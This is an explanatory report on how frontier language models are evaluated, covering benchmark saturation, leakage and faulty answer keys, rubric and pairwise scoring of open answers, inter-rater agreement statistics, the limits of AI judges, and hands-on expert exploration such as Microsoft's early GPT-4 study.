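# Testing the broad capabilities of frontier language models, and how far expert judgement of their answers can be trusted

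## Why fixed tests stopped being enough and how open answers are scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes replies to requests. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. People use them to draft reports, read contracts, suggest diagnoses, repair software and prove theorems, and anyone who builds, buys or regulates them needs a way to assess that work.

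For most of the field's history, language models have usually been tested with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a score, normally the percentage of answers that match the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark more exactly as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school math word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key. This method is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, while only 17.1% used a language model to grade answers and 13.0% used human ratings. The sample stops at 2024, so the share that needs a model or human judge is probably higher now.

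### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark saturates when the best models all score so near the top that their scores no longer separate them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions stop being useful first. Once every serious model answers a question correctly, that question adds the same point to every total, so only the few remaining hard questions separate the models.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical noise they expect in that gap, and call the result R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when it is large. If the best model scores 92% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 90%, their formula gives noise of about 9 percentage points. R is then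 about 0.22 and the index about 0.95, which they class as very high saturation. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends a good deal on how the formula treats the number of questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 400 questions count as 20. With all 400 counted, the same two-point gap gives an index of about 0.38, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The conclusion that some benchmarks are much more worn than others is therefore safer than the conclusion that half of them are worn out.

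Two popular remedies for saturation showed no clear benefit in the same data. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference either, but this evidence is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks. If a test is sound, saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task.

Benchmarks can also leak, meaning that their questions and answers get into a model's training text, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly released base models, which have been through only the first, general stage of training. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question, then wrote out the test's next questions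 and answers in order, in one case with a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, in this way. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four models, at 85.2, but fell to the lowest, at 68.6, when the researchers gave no credit for leaked items.

The adjusted score is a lower bound, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% surely understates how well it programs, but its original score of 100% is not a reliable measure of that either.

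Some answer keys are also wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists incorrect keys, ambiguous questions, and grading software that misreads correct replies. Models that do well overall should succeed more often on a sound question than models that do badly, so the paper's statistical method flags questions with the opposite pattern. Experts who checked the flagged questions confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid, and correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest in the ranking to second place. When the top models score around 95%, a 5% share of invalid questions is as large as all their remaining failures combined.

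*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in GSM8K and other sources into later benchmarks, whose makers had assumed the old labels were correct. Hiring better question writers does not fully solve the problem. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, describes repeated cases in which the model's answer was right and the expert who had written the question was wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, has also needed correction, as *HLE-Verified* (2026) documents.

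### One benchmark with all three faults

SWE-bench Verified shows saturation, leakage and faulty answer keys together. It consists of 500 software repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to change the code to fix it. The model never sees the tests used to score its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model must pass them all. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier one, after software engineers had screened 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task.

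By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or the test. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the bug report never mentioned. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never names, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. Other tasks have tests that check for work the description doesn't mention. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs.

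The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard tasks, so it covers about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that its model tended to fail, so the rate is little evidence about the other 362. A sixth is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI gives on its page about the test, *SWE-bench Verified*. It also partly explains the plateau, because if all 82 tasks were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%.

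Some models passed tasks that looked impossible, and leakage appears to be part of the reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly unsolvable. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the task description did not. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce an original fix, or the wording of a task, in at least some cases. Gemini needed only the task's identification number. These examples prove that leakage took place, but they do not show how much it raised scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a leaked test can inflate its rivals' scores. However, OpenAI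 published the examples, and they include leakage in its own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the new test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. That estimate is a compromise between a review by human engineers, who marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken, and a review by AI agents under human supervision, which marked 27.4%. An independent auditor, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and leakage checks. That would help, but audits also depend on judgement, and the auditors of SWE-Bench Pro differed by a factor of up to two.

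### Four ways to score work that has no key

Software repair comes with tests that a computer can run, although passing them does not guarantee that a project's maintainers would accept the code. Much paid work has no such tests. A legal memo, a treatment plan or a research proposal can be good in many forms, and no answer key could list them all. This report calls these open-ended answers. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, compares scoring them to assessing a job candidate. Few benchmarks include such work, and fewer than 10% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-life tasks. Free text is closer to what people ask for, but it is harder and more expensive to grade.

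Suppose a bakery rents its shop on a ten-year lease and wants a one-page memo on whether it may leave early. The lease lets the tenant leave at any time after the fifth year with six months' written notice, as long as it owes no rent on the day it gives notice. The bakery is in its sixth year and owes one month's rent. Memo A is clear and elegant but wrongly concludes that the bakery can give notice today. Memo B, which is stiff and runs a little over the page, correctly concludes that the bakery must first pay the rent it owes.

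The simplest way to score open answers is by free impression, where the judge reads a memo and gives it an overall mark, say out of ten. This is quick, and it lets the judge reward strengths or penalize faults that nobody foresaw. But one lawyer might give a six to the same memo that another gives an eight, and a hurried reader could easily give Memo A an eight for its prose.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both memos and picks the better one or declares a tie, so judges no longer need to share a scale. A lawyer who checks the lease will choose Memo B, while a reader who does not check it may well choose Memo A. The method only ranks the memos, so one of them could still have won if both had missed the unpaid rent.

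A rubric is a written list of criteria with points attached. Here it might give 4 points for spotting the unpaid rent, 2 for finding the clause on early exit, 2 for stating the notice period, 1 for plain language and 1 for keeping to a page. Memo B then beats Memo A by 8 to 6. The rubric leaves less room for the judge's whims, and a reader can see where each point went. But much of the judgement has moved to whoever wrote the rubric. If plain language were worth 4 points and spotting the unpaid rent only 1, Memo A would win by 9 to 5.

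The last method is comparison with a reference answer. An experienced lawyer writes a model memo, and the judge checks whether the other memos agree with it on the important points. A judge who knows little about leases can do this fairly well. Suppose Memo C advises the bakery to negotiate an exit with the landlord. That may be the best advice, but if the reference does not mention it, Memo C is likely to lose marks. Any mistake in the reference also affects every grade, as a mistake in an answer key would.

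### Who judges, and against what

The judge can be an expert, an ordinary user or another language model, and any of them can use any of the four methods. A property lawyer is most likely to notice the unpaid rent, but is slow and expensive. The baker is the best judge of whether the memo is clear and answers the question, but may not realise that it is wrong. An AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can read thousands of memos in an afternoon, but it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the memo.

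To find out whether any of these judges is right, a researcher needs ground truth, a standard of correctness that does not depend on the judge under test. The strongest kind is a machine-checked proof, in which someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language and a small program verifies every step. Even then, the formal statement may not capture the question people meant to ask. The next strongest is an executed test, where a computer runs the answer and checks the result. It is only as good as its coverage, as SWE-bench Verified showed. Below that is a later outcome, such as a biopsy that confirms or refutes a diagnosis, or a court ruling on the bakery's notice. Outcomes don't depend on the judge's opinion, but they can take years, and luck affects them, so even a careful memo can lose in court.

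The weakest kind is expert consensus, which researchers must often fall back on for open-ended answers. Consensus is itself a judgement, so a study that checks one lawyer's marks against those of a panel of lawyers measures how far lawyers agree. If the whole profession shares a mistake, the study will treat that mistake as correct. Consensus deserves more trust when the experts can show their evidence. In the SWE-bench audit, the engineers had good reason to overrule the executed tests, because they could point to the line of the test that rejected a correct repair.

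A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable, because it gives the same person the same reading every time, but it is not valid, because the reading is not the person's weight. If another scale's readings scattered widely around the true weight, averaging many of them would give roughly the true weight. Averaging would not correct the first scale's error, and another scale of the same make would give the same wrong reading.

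Judges can be erratic or consistently off. For example, when two reviewers in the study by Bean and colleagues coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. A consistent error can be harmless. If a judge marks every memo two points too high, the ranking stays the same. But if the judge adds three points only to elegantly written memos, Memo A's 6 on the first rubric becomes a 9 and overtakes Memo B's 8, and a panel of judges with the same taste will confirm the result.

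We therefore need evidence on both whether judges agree with one another and whether they are right. Comparing two sets of scores for the same answers is enough to show whether judges agree. Checking whether they are right requires independent ground truth, which is hardest to get for the kind of work that needs a judge.

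## What agreement between judges can and cannot prove

Studies of open-ended answers usually report how often their judges agree, but two judges may agree because both are right, because they share a mistake, or by luck. Simple arithmetic helps to separate these cases, and it gives limits on how much a panel of judges, or a few expert labels, can improve on a single judge.

### Correcting agreement for chance

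Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 memos and mark each pass or fail. Each passes 90 memos, and they give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. But two lawyers who each passed 90% of memos at random, without reading them, would agree on 82%, because they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

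κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. For the two lawyers it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The value is low because each lawyer failed ten memos, but only five were the same. That is worrying if the lawyers are meant to catch bad memos, even though they agree on 90% of all the memos.

Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. If each lawyer had passed half of the memos, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can therefore come from careless judges or from a batch in which nearly every answer is good. Studies should also report the raw agreement and the pass rates, so that readers can tell which is the cause. For grades on an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats grades of five and six as a smaller disagreement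 than grades of five and nine.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to messier data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of judges, categorical or numerical ratings, and missing ratings, so researchers tend to use it when many raters each see only part of the material.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between the judges or random error. Some versions ignore a constant difference in strictness and others penalize it. Suppose one lawyer's scores have a variance of 4, and a second lawyer always gives exactly two points more. Their ordinary correlation is 1, but the version of the intraclass correlation that penalizes the difference is only 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, where the 2 is the variance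 between the lawyers. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that a correlation of 1 is compatible with every grade being three points too high, which could decide who passes an exam.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, agreement also carries information about accuracy. Suppose that each memo either contains a legal error or does not, and that two lawyers each judge this correctly with probability p. If they err independently, they are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². On a yes/no matter two wrong judges always agree, so the agreement rate is

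a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1)).

For 80% agreement, the square root of 0.6 is about 0.775 and p is about 0.89. The equation has a second solution, 0.11, because two judges who are nearly always wrong also agree most of the time, so we have to assume that the judges do better than guessing. We also have to assume that they are equally good, because a flawless lawyer and one who is right 80% of the time would also agree on 80% of the memos.

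Independence is the assumption that matters most. Let e be each judge's error rate and w the share of memos that both get wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so a = 1 − 2(e − w), and therefore

e = (1 − a)/2 + w.

When two judges agree on 80% of memos, their average error rate is 10% plus the share of memos they both get wrong. If they are both wrong on 30 of 100 memos, they still agree on 80, but each is right on an average of only 60. So 80% agreement means that the judges' average accuracy is at most 90%, but it could be as low as 10% if there is no limit on their shared mistakes.

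Judges can make the same errors without talking to each other. Suppose a fifth of the memos contain a trap like the bakery's unpaid rent, and each lawyer, working alone, has a one in ten chance of noticing it. Both are always right on the other memos. They agree on all of those and on 82% of the memos with traps, mostly because both miss the trap, so they agree on 96% of memos overall. From that figure, the formula would put each lawyer's accuracy at 98%, when it is actually 82%.

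AI judges have further reasons to share mistakes, since their makers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that, on subjective criteria, AI judges agree with one another about as much as people agree with one another, but agree much less with people. This does not prove that the AI judges are wrong, but it means their agreement with one another is poor evidence that they are right.

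### Pooling many judges

If single judges are erratic, an obvious remedy is to average several of them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the mean of k judges is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If we treat each score as a signal that all the judges pick up plus independent noise from each judge, averaging the scores of k judges leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by k.

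*The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) describes a test in which 16 American law schools put the same one-hour essay question in their contracts exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was .58 for one grader, while the mean grade across all of them had a reliability of .96. Nagl counts 17 professors, for whom the Spearman-Brown formula gives 17 × .58 / (1 + 16 × .58) = .96, and the result for 16 also rounds to .96. Nagl also cites a similar single-grader figure of .63 from BenGER, a recent benchmark of German legal case solutions in which three reviewers could not see each other's grades.

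Researchers can also rearrange the formula to choose the size of a panel. To reach a reliability of R, they need at least R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) judges. If one professor has a reliability of .58, a panel would need three members to reach .75 and 14 to reach .95. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, plans its human ratings in this way. In an earlier collection of drawings, one person's creativity rating had a reliability of .39 and the mean of eight had .84, so five raters per drawing would be enough for .75. *PainterBench* uses 12 because its own pilot covered only 30 drawings, and 12 should be enough to reach the target even at the low end of the estimate.

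The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything the judges share as signal, including their shared biases. Suppose, for illustration, that 38% of the variation in one professor's grades comes from legal quality, 20% from a taste common to all professors, and 42% from personal noise. The reliability of one grader is then .58, as in the study, and the reliability of the mean of 17 is again .96. But the correlation with legal quality rises only from .62 for one professor's grades to .79 for the mean of 17, and adding more professors could not raise it above .81.

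The law professors' pooled grades do show signs of such tastes. They correlated .25 with handwriting quality and .56 with answer length. Length may partly reflect legal skill, since a student who finds more of the legal issues needs more space to discuss them, but handwriting is hard to defend as a measure of it. The average grade from two laymen correlated .63 with the professors' average, and a combination of the student's law school admission test score and the answer's length correlated slightly more strongly, at .68. But Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, also examined 79 essays answering the same question and found that high grades went with writing about major issues and arguing both sides. The professors evidently rewarded legal reasoning, but a reliability of .96 does not show how much of the grade depended on it.

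### The mismatched yardstick

Pooling experts' scores can also mislead researchers who compare an AI judge with people. Suppose three human experts correlate 0.45 with each other, and an AI judge correlates 0.40 with each of them. The AI judge is slightly worse than a typical expert at predicting another expert's scores. But a study may compare its scores with the average of the three experts' scores, which is less noisy than any one expert's.

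To see the effect, rescale all the scores so that each judge's variance is 1. The covariance between the AI judge and the experts' mean is still 0.40, because it is the average of three covariances of 0.40. The variance of the mean is smaller than 1. It adds three variances of 1 and six covariances of 0.45 and divides by 9, which gives 5.7 / 9 = 0.63. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.80, and the correlation between the AI judge and the mean is therefore 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. In general, if the AI judge correlates m with each of k experts who correlate h with each other, its correlation with their mean is

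m / √((1 + (k − 1)h) / k).

A fair comparison holds one expert out and scores both that expert and the AI judge against the mean of the other two. The expert then reaches 0.53 and the AI judge 0.47. Comparing the AI judge's 0.50 with the experts' 0.45 would make it seem to have beaten them, although nothing about the AI judge has changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured this effect on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five AI judges. The criterion with the most checkable standard was whether the answer did what the task required. On that criterion, the average correlation between an AI judge and a single person was 0.418, compared with 0.474 between two people. The AI judges' average correlation rose to 0.519 against the mean of the three people's ratings, exactly as the formula predicts. When Mukherjee and colleagues held one human rater out, that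 person again did better than the average AI judge but slightly worse than the best of the five.

Several of the legal studies that Nagl reviewed make the mismatched comparison. In BenGER, for example, the AI judge correlated .76 with the mean of three reviewers, whose single-grader reliability was .63. If we treat .63 as the correlation between reviewers, the formula gives a correlation of about .66 between the AI judge and a single reviewer. The AI judge still looks about as good as a reviewer, but most of its apparent lead disappears. This is only an estimate, because the two published figures may not cover exactly the same answers.

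Majority votes have the same effect. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, agree on 68% of yes/no questions. An equally accurate AI judge, also erring independently, would agree with the majority of three such people on 74% of them. The opposite error is to compare an expert with a panel mean that includes the expert's own score. With our three experts, this would give a correlation of 0.80 and make the AI judge look much worse than it is.

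### Correcting a cheap judge with a few true labels

If researchers know the true verdict on at least some answers, they can measure a cheap judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 86% of them. Experts then establish the true verdict on another 200 of the model's answers, drawn at random. The AI judge passes 88% of these, but only 81% deserve to pass. The judge is therefore about 7 points too lenient, and the corrected estimate of the model's pass rate is 86 − 7 = 79%.

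The experts' 81% is an unbiased estimate too. But the AI judge passed slightly more of the 200 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the experts got a slightly better batch by chance, and the correction allows for this. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. It works well only if the AI judge's verdicts closely track the true ones. With a weak judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes, so a refined version applies only a fraction of it. With the best choice of fraction, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone.

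Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far such methods can reduce the number of true labels needed. If ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the true ones, then n true labels combined with unlimited AI verdicts give an estimate no more precise than n / (1 − ρ²) true labels would give alone. Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model under test gives a good answer. In that case, 200 true labels combined with AI verdicts are equivalent to at most 400 true labels alone, so the AI judge can at best halve the number of labels experts have to supply.

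Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90 of 100 questions well, and a judge agrees with the true verdicts on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge catches all ten bad answers, and its ten mistakes are good answers that it fails. Half of the 20 answers it fails are then good, so a failed answer is as likely to be good as bad. The judge's passes are reliable, but most of the uncertainty about the model's score comes from the 20 failed answers. The table compares this judge with two others that have the same agreement rate.

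| Judge's verdicts on 100 answers, 10 of them bad | Agreement with the truth | Kappa | Error in the pass rate | What 200 true labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 0 | 10 points too high | 200 |
| Misses five bad answers and fails five good ones | 90% | 0.44 | none | about 250 |
| Catches all ten bad answers and fails ten good ones | 90% | 0.62 | 10 points too low | 360 |

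The agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of a judge's bias or usefulness. In this example, the unbiased judge is less useful than the one that is 10 points too harsh, because researchers can correct for constant harshness but cannot recover the bad answers a judge has missed. They also don't know in advance whether a judge is unbiased for a new model, and need labels to find out.

Dorner and colleagues show that, without any correction, a judge with 90% agreement can put a model's score up to 10 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two models, it can reverse their order unless their true scores are more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so an evaluator who relied on agreement alone would need agreement above 99%.

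Rankings can even come out backwards. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and researchers use its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more. It differs from the key only on those five, so it scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it is the better model, but it differs from the key on 15 questions and scores 85. Real models also miss some questions that the judge gets right, but the ranking still changed a great deal when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, to mark ten stronger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

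### When the limit applies

The theorem assumes that each answer has a true yes/no score and that experts check a random sample of answers. It also requires the method to be unbiased for any model, without relying on prior knowledge of how the judge errs on particular kinds of question. Its most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at answering. Dorner and colleagues consider this typical when a new model is better than the models available to judge it.

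The last condition fails when checking is easier than answering, for example when the judge has a good reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from two to four. The condition can also fail on a hard test. Suppose a model answers half of the questions well, and a judge is right about 90% of both the good and the bad answers. By the same formula, 200 labels are worth about 550. The limit is therefore tightest on tests where the model does well.

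Pairwise comparisons between similar models also fall outside the condition, since each model wins about half the time, but the saving may still be small. If the judge's errors fall evenly on wins and losses, it must agree with the experts on more than 85% of comparisons to save more than half of the labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench, a set of chat requests with expert comparisons, the best possible gain with GPT-4 as judge always stayed below a factor of two. On MMLU it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, although letting the judge express its confidence raised the gains a little. These were models from 2024, but the theorem does not depend on their age. It also applies to any cheap judge, including crowd workers who stand in for experts.

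*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest form of this idea, a judge is known to pass 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it passes 80% of a new model's answers, the true share of good answers is (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 80%. An evaluator who reuses error rates measured on older models could avoid collecting many new labels, but would have to assume that the judge still rejects 80% of bad answers. That assumption is least safe for the newest models, because a better model may make subtler mistakes.

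### How many raters for each answer

Evaluators with a fixed budget also have to choose between many answers with one rating each and fewer answers with several. If the aim is a model's average score, the arithmetic favours more answers. With N answers and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the average is

V/N + E/(NK),

where V is the variance between answers and E is the variance of the raters' noise. For a fixed budget of NK ratings the second term stays the same, while the first grows as N shrinks. Take the law professors' proportions, with V = 0.58 and E = 0.42, and a budget of 1,000 ratings. One rating each for 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 0.03, while ten ratings each for 100 answers gives 0.08. Spearman-Brown recommends panels because it concerns a different aim, a reliable score for each individual answer.

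Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*, a paper from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They started with real human ratings, such as those of 107,620 social media comments for toxicity and 350 chatbot conversations for safety. From these they simulated human ratings and the outputs of two models, one made worse by added errors. They then varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item, and looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could detect the difference between the models.

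The best number of raters per item depended on the scoring method. When a model's score was how often it matched the raters' majority verdict, one or two raters worked best for four of the five real sets of ratings. For the fifth, a question with 12 possible answers, 100 raters worked best. In one example with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model came out ahead in 86% of simulations when 2,500 comments had one rating each, but in only 56% when 100 comments had 25 ratings each.

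Checking only whether a model matches the majority ignores how the raters were divided. Pandita and colleagues also measured the distance between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of human answers. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and the model calls it toxic in 90% of its answers, the distance is 0.3. For this measure, the smallest successful budgets were between 250 and 1,000 ratings, with 40 to 240 raters per item.

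In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluators often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. This advice suits evaluators who care about the range of opinion, but Korn and Welty acknowledge that it does not apply to a majority verdict. Small budgets also limit the number of items. The best result for the toxicity comments used 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment, which covers only about eight comments. Eight items are too few to assess a model's broad abilities, however well they separated two simulated models. Pandita and colleagues also tried only one way of adding errors and could not afford to check the results on newly collected ratings.

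Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases where the best use of a budget was to collect as many as 100 ratings per item. The difference probably depends largely on whether the score uses only an average or majority, or the whole spread of ratings.

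These calculations can also be too optimistic if they treat every rating as independent. A strict rater is strict on every item, so two ratings from that person contain less information than one rating from each of two people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits, the best number of raters for the chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 on one measure.

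### When more than one rating is right

All the methods that compare a judge with the truth assume that each answer has one correct rating, but some answers have several. For example, a reader may think it equally reasonable to call a sarcastic comment toxic or not toxic. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such a reader has to choose only one rating on a form.

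Suppose 100 raters label a comment. Of these, 30 think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think both are. If those 40 all choose "not toxic", it becomes the majority label by 70 to 30. If they all choose "toxic", the majority label changes, although no one has changed their mind about the comment. An AI judge with the same views as the raters may look inaccurate merely because it chooses the other label when both seem reasonable, while another may look accurate because it shares the raters' habit when forced to choose.

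Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters tick every option they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions. Their model of ratings separates real differences of interpretation from inattention and from the effect of forcing raters to pick one option. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that the standard method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. In the revised version of the paper, which covers more tasks and models, the largest loss was 31%. Both figures are the worst cases they found, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

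The problem also affects the corrections in the previous sections, because the few expert labels they treat as true may also be forced choices. A correction would then move the AI judge's scores towards the choices experts tend to make in doubtful cases. More labels would make the result more precise but would not fix this.

Low agreement can come from gaps in the grading rules as well as from careless judges. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only .36 overall, but .75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Where the regulation did not address the issue, 22 of 26 AI judges gave scores at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Adding more of these AI judges to a panel would have raised its reliability and made the minority reading even less likely to count.

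## Experts exploring a model by hand

Before anyone chooses the questions for these calculations, experts often spend weeks or months with a new model, inventing tasks, following up on surprising answers and writing down what happened. Their accounts resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes a single unusual patient. Both can establish that something is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

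### GPT-4 and the unicorn

In 2022 researchers at Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, began to examine an early, unreleased version of GPT-4. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, March 2023), reported that the model could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology at close to human level. The researchers concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can.

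Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, explained on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023) why the team had set benchmarks aside. They did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, so that text might have included any public test. Google had hidden a code in BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tests, to reveal whether a model had been trained on its files, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Most existing tests were also too easy for it. Exams designed for people could miss GPT-4's weaknesses. It did very well in mock interviews for programming jobs, but interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, which GPT-4 could not do.

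The team therefore invented tasks that they thought nobody had written down before. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents, and it wrote code for a crude but recognisable one. He was fairly sure that no such code existed online, but could not search the training data to check. Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* describes a variation that gave better evidence. The researchers heavily altered the code, removed the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore the unicorn. The model had to work out which shapes formed the head and where the horn belonged, and it succeeded. A memorised drawing would have been little help, because the researchers had just changed the code.

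Other tasks combined subjects that rarely appear together. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a syndicated New York Times story, mentions a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes and a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron for US president. The training text is unlikely to contain a complete answer to such a task, but it may contain the parts. Euclid's proof about primes is in many textbooks, so the rhyming version tests a model's ability to write verse more than its ability to do mathematics.

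The team also looked for failures. When they asked GPT-4 which digit of a sum to change to get a different result, it guessed wrong and then defended its guess. Bubeck also named proving new theorems as a clear limit, and wondered what people would make of a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. That question soon became practical. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof in November 2026 and released it as computer-checkable code, reportedly about 17 million lines long.

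### What the critics objected to

The Microsoft researchers acknowledged in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. In the Khaleej Times story, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed to this admission and accused big companies of using the research-paper format for publicity.

Striking successes can make a weak model look strong. If a model succeeds on 2% of hard tasks, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Selected failures can also make a strong model look weak. Eisenstein cites a preprint in which the AI researcher Konstantine Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, judged its performance inadequate and concluded that it could not reason at all. Every example in both papers could be accurate, because neither gives a success rate on a defined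 set of tasks.

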